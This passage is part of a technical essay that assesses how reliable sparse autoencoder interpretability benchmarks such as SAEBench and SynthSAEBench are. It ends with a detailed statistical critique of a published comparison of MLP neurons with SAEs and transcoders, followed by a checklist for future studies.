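On single-latent sparse probing, retraining the same variant with another seed changed the score far more than switching variants did, and many of the other scores have the same problem. For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If each winner were picked at random from the four variants, this would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin therefore treats the result as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

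A low share doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because the four SAEs may have been almost equally good at what it measures. The method also counts steady improvement during training as snapshot noise, which lowers the share for metrics that respond to training as they should. Another 12 scores had shares between 10% and 20%. Noise alone produces a share above 10% about 2% of the time, which would account for less than one of the 34 scores, so some of those 12 probably reflect a real but small difference. In practice, a new variant needs several training runs before its score on most of SAEBench is worth reporting.

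### Building features with known answers

None of these tests shows that a high score means good features. For that, a researcher has to know what the true features are, which is the purpose of SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each artificial activation vector as

x = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

where n is 16,384, each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1 in a 768-dimensional space, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths cᵢ are zero on any sample, and about 34 features are active on average.

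The features have some of the structure of real concepts. Most of them (10,880 of 16,384) belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has four children, down to a depth of three. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. Only one of the four children can be active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare. Features are also weakly correlated across the whole set.

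An SAE trains on x alone, without access to the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a width of 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are probably narrower than the number of features there too. They then score the SAE in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosines. It measures whether the SAE found the right directions.
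- F1 treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. It measures whether the latent is active at the right times.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. For sparse probing, a classifier had to detect whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was active. For TPP, the classes were four sibling features. For SCR, they were two features from different trees that were made to occur together in the training data. Tasks on features too rare for the SAEs to learn served as a negative control, since a good score on them would not come from a latent for that feature.

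Chanin also included a perfect oracle and three damaged SAEs. The oracle's latents are the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right activations. Two damaged SAEs had random weights, and the third had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents.

The rank correlations below show how closely each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs matched their ranking by true quality. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

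| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, one latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

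Sparse probing does best, which is good evidence that it measures something real, but its scores saturate easily. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The table is only indirect evidence for sae-probes, because the artificial tasks follow the ordinary version of sparse probing.

TPP has no setting that passes both tests. With 10 deletions it rose during training but had no relation to MCC, while with 500 it followed MCC but fell during training. It also tracked MCC better on features that the SAEs had not been expected to learn (0.42 with 10 deletions) than on features that they had been expected to learn. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained on a random version of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. They cautioned that the classifiers started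 from a lower accuracy on the random model, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

The evidence against SCR with 10 deletions is more mixed. Its correlation of 0.65 is nearly as high as that of single-latent probing. But the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, which should be impossible for a measure of quality. This may be because SCR deletes a fixed number of latents. The oracle keeps a spurious feature in a single latent, so the other nine deletions can only remove useful information. This would also explain why better SAEs scored worse when the number of deletions was large.

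The metric is also sensitive to minor settings. Raising the batch size used to train its classifiers from 16 to 64 lowered its correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54, on a set that included the oracle and the damaged SAEs. Chanin also reports that the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across versions of the artificial data. That range is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three alternative versions had only five trained SAEs each, and the rank correlation between unrelated orderings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

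These results depend on how closely the artificial data resembles a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features the data should have or how correlated they should be, and that real networks may have structure the researchers did not anticipate.

### Metrics without a ground-truth test

Automated interpretability and RAVEL cannot run on artificial vectors, because automated interpretability needs text for a judge to describe and RAVEL needs a language model that can answer questions about entities such as Paris. Both metrics are repeatable and improve with training, but nobody has used artificial vectors to show that they rank SAEs by true quality. Chanin also left out absorption, because it diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning, because it needs a chat model.

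Chanin could also build the damaged SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, so they are a partial substitute. The scores below come from a reduced version of the tests and can be compared only with one another.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
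| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

After the shuffle, every latent is active on the same text as before but has another latent's decoder direction. The SAE no longer reconstructs anything and would be useless for steering, yet it scored the same as the original on probing metrics and automated interpretability. This confirms that these metrics don't measure the latents' decoder directions.

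RAVEL and SCR detected the damage clearly. TPP's drop was proportionally large, but at 0.042 over three runs it was slightly less than the 0.048 that Chanin's own formula requires. On RAVEL, the damaged SAEs scored well below 0.50, the score for an edit that has no effect. This is probably because RAVEL runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction, and a shuffled decoder produces a meaningless vector. RAVEL may therefore have detected a broken reconstruction more than a poorly separated concept.

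Chanin advises dropping SCR and TPP. RAVEL would then be the only one of the six metrics that tests directions, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B. Researchers studying other models would have to rely on reconstruction or on tests from outside the suite.

The last column also gives context for the automated interpretability scores. For each latent, the judge in SAEBench sees 10 random excerpts and four that activate the latent. A judge that rejected all 14 would be right on the 10 random ones and score 0.71. The SAE with random weights did no better. A score of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it would be if the baseline were 0.50.

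### Disagreement that comes from noise

If all the metrics measured one underlying quality, they would rank SAEs similarly. Chanin checked this by computing the rank correlation between every pair of metrics, using only metrics whose signal was at least as large as their noise. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08, which is close to no agreement, for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs.

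Most of the drop probably comes from noise. When the true differences are small, each metric's ranking is largely random, so any agreement between two metrics is mostly chance. Each correlation is also very coarse because it compares two rankings of only four SAEs. The correlation between unrelated rankings of four items has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the value of −0.4 between sparse probing with one latent and with 10, which Chanin calls a stark disagreement, is unremarkable.

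The averages also give extra weight to metrics with many settings. SCR and TPP are each counted up to seven times, once for each number of deletions, so 0.44 partly measures how well these two rejected metrics agree across their own settings and with the other metrics.

### Disagreement that more runs would not remove

Other disagreements persist however often a researcher repeats the tests, as with the two Gemma SAEs from the first example. The narrower one scored higher on single-latent probing and on SCR with 10 deletions (0.287 against 0.174). The wider one scored higher on automated interpretability (0.839 against 0.820) and on RAVEL's average (0.706 against 0.696). All four gaps exceed the threshold for five runs, so the metrics must be measuring different properties of the two SAEs.

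The metrics also rank the Matryoshka variants differently. On all three training seeds, the variant with one nested subset had the lowest reconstruction error, while the variant with two had the highest sae-probes score with five latents. The best choice of SAE therefore depends on whether a researcher wants the best reconstruction or the best concept detectors.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale when they compared seven designs. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best, or close to it, on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Other designs also changed rank. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than p-anneal SAEs but showed more absorption. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction,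 but wide ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at single-latent probing.

Five metrics favour Matryoshka SAEs, including the two that Chanin rejects. The other three (absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing) still show the advantage, as do tests on artificial data. In those tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, and this held when they varied the correlations, the depth of the trees and how often features were active. Reconstruction error is the most repeatable measure in SAEBench, but the SAE with the most accurate reconstruction isn't necessarily the one with the best features.

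Width and sparsity also pull the metrics in different directions. The trends that Karvonen and colleagues report are:

| Metric | Effect of a wider dictionary | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Low |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka | Moderate |

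SAEs with a high L0 also score better on RAVEL, while those with a moderate L0 tend to score best on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The effect of width is less certain than the table implies, because they trained every SAE on the same number of tokens, and wider SAEs may need more.

Even when the true features are known and quality can be measured exactly, two metrics can rank SAEs differently, so no single L0 is best on every metric. On the artificial data, a higher L0 makes latents active more often, so they detect more occurrences of their features but also produce more false positives. For most designs, F1 fell as L0 rose, while MCC held steady or rose slightly because extra activations don't change a latent's direction.

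Zhang and Wang report a related conflict in SAEBench's data. Two of their five criteria, coverage of concepts and a single meaning per feature, had a rank correlation of −0.66 across SAEs, and of −0.88 among SAEs with about 4,000 latents. They argue that a small dictionary must sacrifice one for the other. Sparsity may account for part of this, since a lower L0 tends to improve descriptions but worsen reconstruction. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 would show how much of the conflict remains.

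When two metrics favour different sets of features, researchers can run both metrics several times to check whether the disagreement is real. For each metric, they compare the gap between the two sets' scores with that metric's threshold. If either gap is too small, there is no disagreement to explain yet. If both are large enough, averaging the metrics would hide a real choice between the two sets.

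### What remains unknown about neurons

Chanin audited only SAEs, so none of the thresholds comes from MLP neurons. The audit covered a handful of models, and the tests of training and of similar SAEs used only Gemma-2-2B. Scores for neurons might be noisier, for example if many neurons detect a concept about equally well and a new seed changes which one a probe selects. A researcher can check by scoring the neurons five times and using the standard deviation of those scores. Training noise is harder to measure for neurons because, while researchers can retrain an SAE with another seed, a published model's neurons come from a single training run. The result therefore applies only to that model.

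A more serious limitation of the ground-truth test is that SynthSAEBench contains no neurons to score. A metric might rank SAEs correctly and still be biased towards sparse dictionaries, or towards dense neurons, when a researcher compares the two. The correlation of 0.70 between single-latent probing and MCC doesn't rule out this bias, because every trained SAE in that test was sparse.

Karvonen and colleagues report only one comparison with MLP neurons. Published Gemma SAEs scored clearly higher, but the metric was automated interpretability, which has no ground-truth test and ignores the directions that features write. An easy control would be to shuffle the value vectors among a layer's neurons. This would leave the neurons' description and probing scores unchanged, while a drop in any other score would show that it depends on what the neurons write.

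## A published comparison, read line by line

Ye and colleagues ran SAEBench on the neurons of five language models and on SAEs and transcoders trained on the same layers. They presented the results at NeurIPS 2025 and concluded that neurons and learned features are about equally interpretable. Several of their scores mean something different when compared with random baselines and with the noise measurements that Chanin published in 2026 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

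Chanin measured noise on residual-stream SAEs, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whereas Ye and colleagues scored features of feed-forward outputs. Chanin's thresholds may therefore not apply to Ye and colleagues' results. Finding out would require scoring Ye and colleagues' features several times.

### The design and the scores

The five models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and the tests covered every layer. The comparison used only published SAEs, all trained on feed-forward outputs. Published transcoders were available only for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. Ye and colleagues scored the neurons with all activations kept and with only the ten largest kept, then repeated both tests with normalised value vectors.

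The main results are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Probing uses five features per concept, and SCR deletes 20 features.

| Features | Explained variance | Absorption | Probing | Descriptions | RAVEL isolation | RAVEL cause | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SAE | 0.699 | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0.170 |
| Gemma, transcoder | 0.637 | 0.025 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.940 | 0.010 | 0.104 |
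| Gemma, plain neurons | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.952 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Gemma, top-10 neurons | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.943 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Gemma, random model | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.798 | 0.679 | – | – | 0.004 |
| Llama, SAE | 0.594 | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.219 |
| Llama, plain neurons | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.876 | 0.751 | 0.955 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| Llama, top-10 neurons | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.954 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
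| Llama, random model | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.837 | 0.656 | – | – | 0.053 |

Higher is better for every metric except absorption, where lower is better. This includes RAVEL's cause score, which Ye and colleagues define as the share of edits that succeed, so the downward arrow beside it in the original table must be a mistake.

The main text describes the random rows as randomly initialised language models, while the table's caption mentions only randomly initialised feed-forward layers. In either case, their explained variance of 1.000 means that these features are plain neurons with every activation kept, so they are a matched control only for plain neurons. A matched control for the SAE would be another SAE trained on the random model, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, and one for the top-10 neurons would be the random model's own top 10 neurons.

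### What the error ranges measure

Ye and colleagues give each score a range, such as 0.782 ± 0.274 for the Gemma SAE's descriptions, and describe it as two standard errors. With ranges this wide, no difference between neurons and SAEs would be meaningful. They make this argument on their project page, where they say the gaps typically lie within the variation between seeds or layers.

But 0.274 is far too large to be the uncertainty of an average over 1,000 features, SAEBench's default sample. If it were two standard errors, the standard deviation between features would be 0.137 × √1000, or about 4.3, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. It is more likely to be two standard deviations of the individual features' scores. In that case, the standard error of the average is 0.137 / √1000, or about 0.004, which matches the standard deviation Chanin found when scoring one SAE repeatedly.

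As implemented, normalising the neurons changes only the decode step, so any difference in description scores between the normalised and ordinary versions must be noise. The four pairs in the table differ by 0.004, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.000. This suggests that the judge is about as consistent on neurons as on latents, though the differences exclude sampling noise if both versions used the same sample of neurons.

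### Descriptions

Subtracting the random row from each score gives the following margins.

| Features | Descriptions, Gemma | Descriptions, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Transcoder | 0.111 | – | 0.056 | – |
| Plain neurons | 0.031 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| Top-10 neurons | 0.093 | 0.151 | −0.030 | −0.005 |

On descriptions, the SAE beats the plain neurons by 0.072 on Gemma and 0.066 on Llama, both well above Chanin's threshold of 0.016 for comparing two single runs. On Gemma, the SAE beats the random model by more than three times as much as the plain neurons do.

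The top-10 neurons come much closer. They trail the SAE by 0.010 on both models, which is below the threshold, and the Gemma transcoder by 0.018, which is just above it.

The margin of 0.093 for the Gemma top-10 neurons is probably too large. Keeping only ten activations raised the trained neurons' score by 0.062. If it raised the random model's score by the same amount, the margin would fall to 0.031, no larger than the plain neurons' margin. The SAE's margin could shrink too, because SAEs trained on random models can also get good description scores.

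The mix of texts in the judge's test also matters. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, four of the judge's 14 texts activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.714. The Gemma SAE scores 0.068 above that baseline and the top-10 neurons score 0.058 above it, but the plain neurons score slightly below it.

The appendix by Ye and colleagues instead describes a test with exactly two activating texts out of 14. On that test, always answering "inactive" would score 0.857, higher than every description score in the table. They may have described SAEBench's test incorrectly, but a reader cannot interpret the raw scores without knowing which version they ran.

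Neither figure is a reliable lower bound for plain neurons' scores. A plain neuron has some activation on almost every token, so a random text may count as activating it. The neuron's low score could then partly reflect how the test defines activity. Reporting the activation threshold, and accuracy separately for the two kinds of text, would show whether it does.

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge instead of SAEBench's default, GPT-4o mini. Their scores can therefore be compared with one another but not with published SAEBench scores, and the noise threshold might differ too.

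### Probing and absorption

On Gemma, the SAE scores 0.019 higher than plain neurons in probing, which is above Chanin's threshold of 0.012 for five latents. On Llama, it scores 0.003 higher, which is below that threshold. Ye and colleagues describe neurons as comparable or slightly better at probing, but in their main table the SAE scores higher on both models.

The top-10 neurons do worse than the random model on both Llama (0.832 against 0.837) and Gemma (0.030 lower), though the Llama difference is within the noise. The random model keeps all of its activations, which helps a classifier, so its higher score doesn't mean that training made the neurons less informative. A fair test would prune the random model's neurons too.

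The random scores show that little of a probing score depends on training. The random Gemma model scores 0.298 above the chance level of 0.50, which is 86% of the SAE's margin of 0.346. In their appendix, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can learn unintended signals in the datasets, since even random feed-forward layers give reasonable results.

Neurons appear to do better than SAEs on absorption, where lower scores are better. They score 0.000, against 0.087 for the Gemma SAE and 0.097 for the Llama SAE. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that neurons are less redundant, with concepts split among fewer features. But the metric doesn't penalise harmless splitting, and a low score can also mean that no main feature exists. The random model has learned nothing, yet it also scores lower than both SAEs, with 0.007 on Gemma and 0.002 on Llama.

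The zeros are also hard to reconcile with the default settings that Ye and colleagues say they used. Under the defaults published by Karvonen and colleagues, every feature outside the main set can count as absorbing, however small its contribution. Suppose a concept has a strength of 10 in the activation vector, the main neurons contribute 0.2, and thousands of other neurons make small positive contributions that add up to 15. The absorption score is then 15 / 15.2, or 0.99. Plain neurons should therefore often score close to 1. A score of 0.000 suggests that Ye and colleagues used a stricter version of the metric that ignores small contributions. Until someone reruns the test and reports the main neurons' F1 scores, the result isn't good evidence for either kind of feature.

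### Reconstruction

Plain neurons have an explained variance of 1 by construction, so the useful comparison is between the SAEs and the pruned neurons. Pruning to ten neurons lowers explained variance to 0.160 on Gemma and 0.238 on Llama, while the SAEs reach 0.699 and 0.594.

On Gemma, part of this gap comes from unequal sparsity, because the SAE has about 100 active latents per token and the pruned baseline has only 10 neurons. 98.4% of Gemma's neurons were in the top 10 at least once, so the pruning did not simply keep the same few neurons each time.

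The pruning also means that no single set of neurons has all the strengths in the table. Plain neurons reconstruct perfectly but have poor descriptions, while top-10 neurons have good descriptions but reconstruct badly and do worse at probing. Combining the better neuron score from each column would not describe either set.

Ye and colleagues tested other values of k and found that larger ones improved probing but lowered description scores. In the caption to that result, they equate a higher k with higher sparsity, which is backwards because a higher k keeps more neurons active.

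### RAVEL edits that almost never work

Ye and colleagues give RAVEL more weight than the other disentanglement metrics because they found its results consistent across models and kinds of feature. They observe that neurons and learned features both work well for isolating attributes but poorly for changing them.

The cause scores are at most 0.012, so at least 98.8% of the edits failed. High isolation means little when so few edits work. Averaging the two parts gives 0.494 for the Gemma SAE, 0.475 for the transcoder, 0.482 for plain neurons and 0.476 for top-10 neurons. All four are slightly below the 0.50 that an edit with no effect would score. The averages are close because almost no edits worked, so they don't show which features separate attributes better.

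The test can work on this model. Chanin measured a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736 for a published residual-stream SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with about 16,000 latents, the same width as the one Ye and colleagues used, scored 0.655 and 0.736. Width and a one-layer difference therefore cannot explain cause scores near zero.

Ye and colleagues do not explain the near-zero scores in their appendix, but the most likely reason is where the edits take place. By layer 13, the residual stream at the token "Paris" contains the token's embedding and everything that the 13 earlier layers added. An edit through a residual-stream SAE can change all of this, whereas an edit to the output of one feed-forward layer leaves the earlier contributions in place. Those contributions may be enough for the model to keep answering "France".

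This explanation fits the similar failure of the SAE, the transcoder and the neurons. It also fits results from six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which the neurons' cause scores ranged from 0.013 to 0.044. A control that replaced the layer's entire output for "Paris" with its output for "Tokyo" would test the explanation directly. If the model still answered "France", no choice of features at that layer could pass, and researchers would need to edit several layers together or use another test.

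The prompts may also make the results less reliable for models other than Gemma. Chanin found that SAEBench's RAVEL code has prompts only for Gemma-2-2B, and Ye and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the test to Llama and Pythia. If a model can't answer a prompt correctly before the edit, its answer afterwards is weak evidence about the features. This might help explain why the isolation score was only 0.411 for plain neurons in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

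### The large SAE lead on SCR

SAEs have their largest relative advantage on SCR, where they score about four times as high as plain neurons (0.170 against 0.041 on Gemma, and 0.219 against 0.048 on Llama). Ye and colleagues call the advantage slight but consistent and note that the scores are close to zero. With 20 deletions, Chanin's measurements imply noise thresholds of about 0.043 for a Gemma SAE of the same width and 0.020 for a Llama SAE. The SAEs' leads of 0.129 and 0.171 are much larger, so noise is unlikely to explain them.

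Chanin advises against using SCR at all because of problems with its validity. Ye and colleagues had already warned that scores for the same features could range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many were deleted. Deleting only 20 features also favours sparse dictionaries over plain neurons.

The wrapped layer may have another disadvantage. SCR subtracts the deleted features' contributions from the vector that the biased classifier takes as input. An SAE's features reconstruct that same vector, but the neuron wrapper and the transcoder take the layer's input and produce its output. If the classifier was trained on the layer's input, subtracting a neuron's value vector would remove a direction that belongs to the output. Deleting a neuron might then fail to correct the classifier even if the neuron perfectly represented gender. Ye and colleagues do not describe how they handled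 this.

Rejecting SCR removes the strongest numerical evidence against the study's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that neurons and SAEs separate concepts equally well. RAVEL is uninformative too, so the study leaves that question open.

### What the human ratings can detect

In a separate test, one of the researchers rated 50 randomly chosen features of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, reading the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly. A feature counted as superficial if it responded to a surface pattern, such as the word "now", and conceptual if it responded to a broader idea, such as recipes or the coast. After practising on labelled examples, the researcher also tried to guess where each feature came from.

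| Features | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Origin guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 86% |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | 28% |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 | 13% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 18% |

On their poster, Ye and colleagues emphasise that the numbers of conceptual features are similar, ranging from 8 to 11 in samples of 50. But these samples are too small to show that the true rates are similar. For the SAE, 9 out of 50 is 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%. The difference between the SAE and plain neurons is two percentage points, with an interval from about −13 to +17. Even if one method had twice as many conceptual features as another, 36% against 18%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about half the time.

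The ratings do suggest one difference. The annotator found 27 of the 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 14 of the plain neurons and 15 of the SAE latents. A gap as large as that between the transcoder features and the plain neurons would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a single comparison. The evidence is weaker because there are six possible pairs of methods to compare, but it is still worth following up. Most of the transcoder's advantage comes from superficial features.

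The annotator also judged 126 of the 200 features uninterpretable, so "equally interpretable" here mostly means that a person could not make sense of most features of either kind. The ratings cover only the strongest activations, on which neurons tend to do relatively well.

The test was also not fully blind. The annotator could usually recognise plain neurons, so the ratings of those neurons could reflect the annotator's expectations.

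Ye and colleagues interpret the low guessing accuracy for the other three kinds as evidence that the features are similar. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. The SAE's 13% is low enough to suggest that the annotator may have noticed a real difference but attributed it to the wrong origin. A table of the annotator's guesses for each kind would show whether this happened. Also, 13% of 50 is 6.5 features, so either the annotator judged a different number of SAE latents or the percentage is wrong.

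### Finding no difference and showing equality

Failing to find a difference is evidence of equality only if the test could have detected a difference that matters. To show equality, researchers need to choose the largest difference they consider negligible, then show that the whole interval for the measured difference falls within that limit in either direction.

The description scores for top-10 neurons come closest to meeting this standard. The SAE leads by 0.010, and Chanin's threshold gives an interval from about −0.006 to 0.026. The two are equivalent on this test if a difference of 0.03 is negligible, but the result is inconclusive if the limit is 0.02. The SAE has the same lead on Llama, which makes a small real advantage for SAEs more likely. The interval from the human ratings is too wide to support equivalence under any reasonable limit.

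Ye and colleagues' conclusion that neurons are a strong baseline therefore holds. Ten neurons per token have description scores close to those of learned latents, and plain neurons are nearly as good for probing. A claim that an SAE or transcoder improves interpretability is incomplete without this comparison. The paper's finding that SAEs have an advantage on descriptions also holds, but their advantage over plain neurons is larger than the "minimal" improvement described on the poster.

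The results do not support the broader claim of similar quality across SAEBench. RAVEL and absorption provide almost no evidence for it, and the SCR scores, though unreliable, count against it. The poster by Ye and colleagues makes the results look more uniform than they are because its chart includes explained variance, descriptions, probing and RAVEL isolation but omits the near-zero cause scores and the SCR scores.

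Ye and colleagues also argue that wider feed-forward layers would not make neurons more interpretable. Across Pythia models whose layers range from 2,048 to 20,480 neurons, description scores for plain neurons fell from 0.727 to 0.693. This is evidence against assuming that larger models have clearer neurons, but the models also differ in depth and ability, so it does not isolate the effect of layer width. The suggestion that transcoders invent features is also unresolved, since unmatched directions can be combinations of neurons.

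### A checklist for the next comparison

Repeating the scores would not have required much more computation. Ye and colleagues used about 1,400 GPU hours in total, and evaluating a layer took between one hour for Pythia-70M and four for Gemma-2-9B. Fewer layers and more repeats would have made the main table easier to interpret. A researcher planning a similar study should:

1. Compare features of the same layer's output at equal L0, and report the number of live features on each side.
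2. Build a random control for every kind of feature, including top-k neurons and an SAE trained on the random model.
3. Score each set of features at least five times, and report the noise in the average separately from the spread between features or datasets.
4. Report description accuracy separately for activating and non-activating texts, together with the score for always answering "inactive".
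5. Report RAVEL's cause and isolation scores separately, and replace the layer's whole output to check that an edit there can work at all.
6. Check that each classifier reads the same vector that the features write, especially for neurons and transcoders.
7. Use several annotators who don't know the hypothesis, with enough features to detect a difference that matters. Distinguishing 18% from 28% reliably takes about 270 features per method.
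8. Decide before running the tests which metrics count and how small a difference is negligible, then report all of those metrics for the same version of the neurons.
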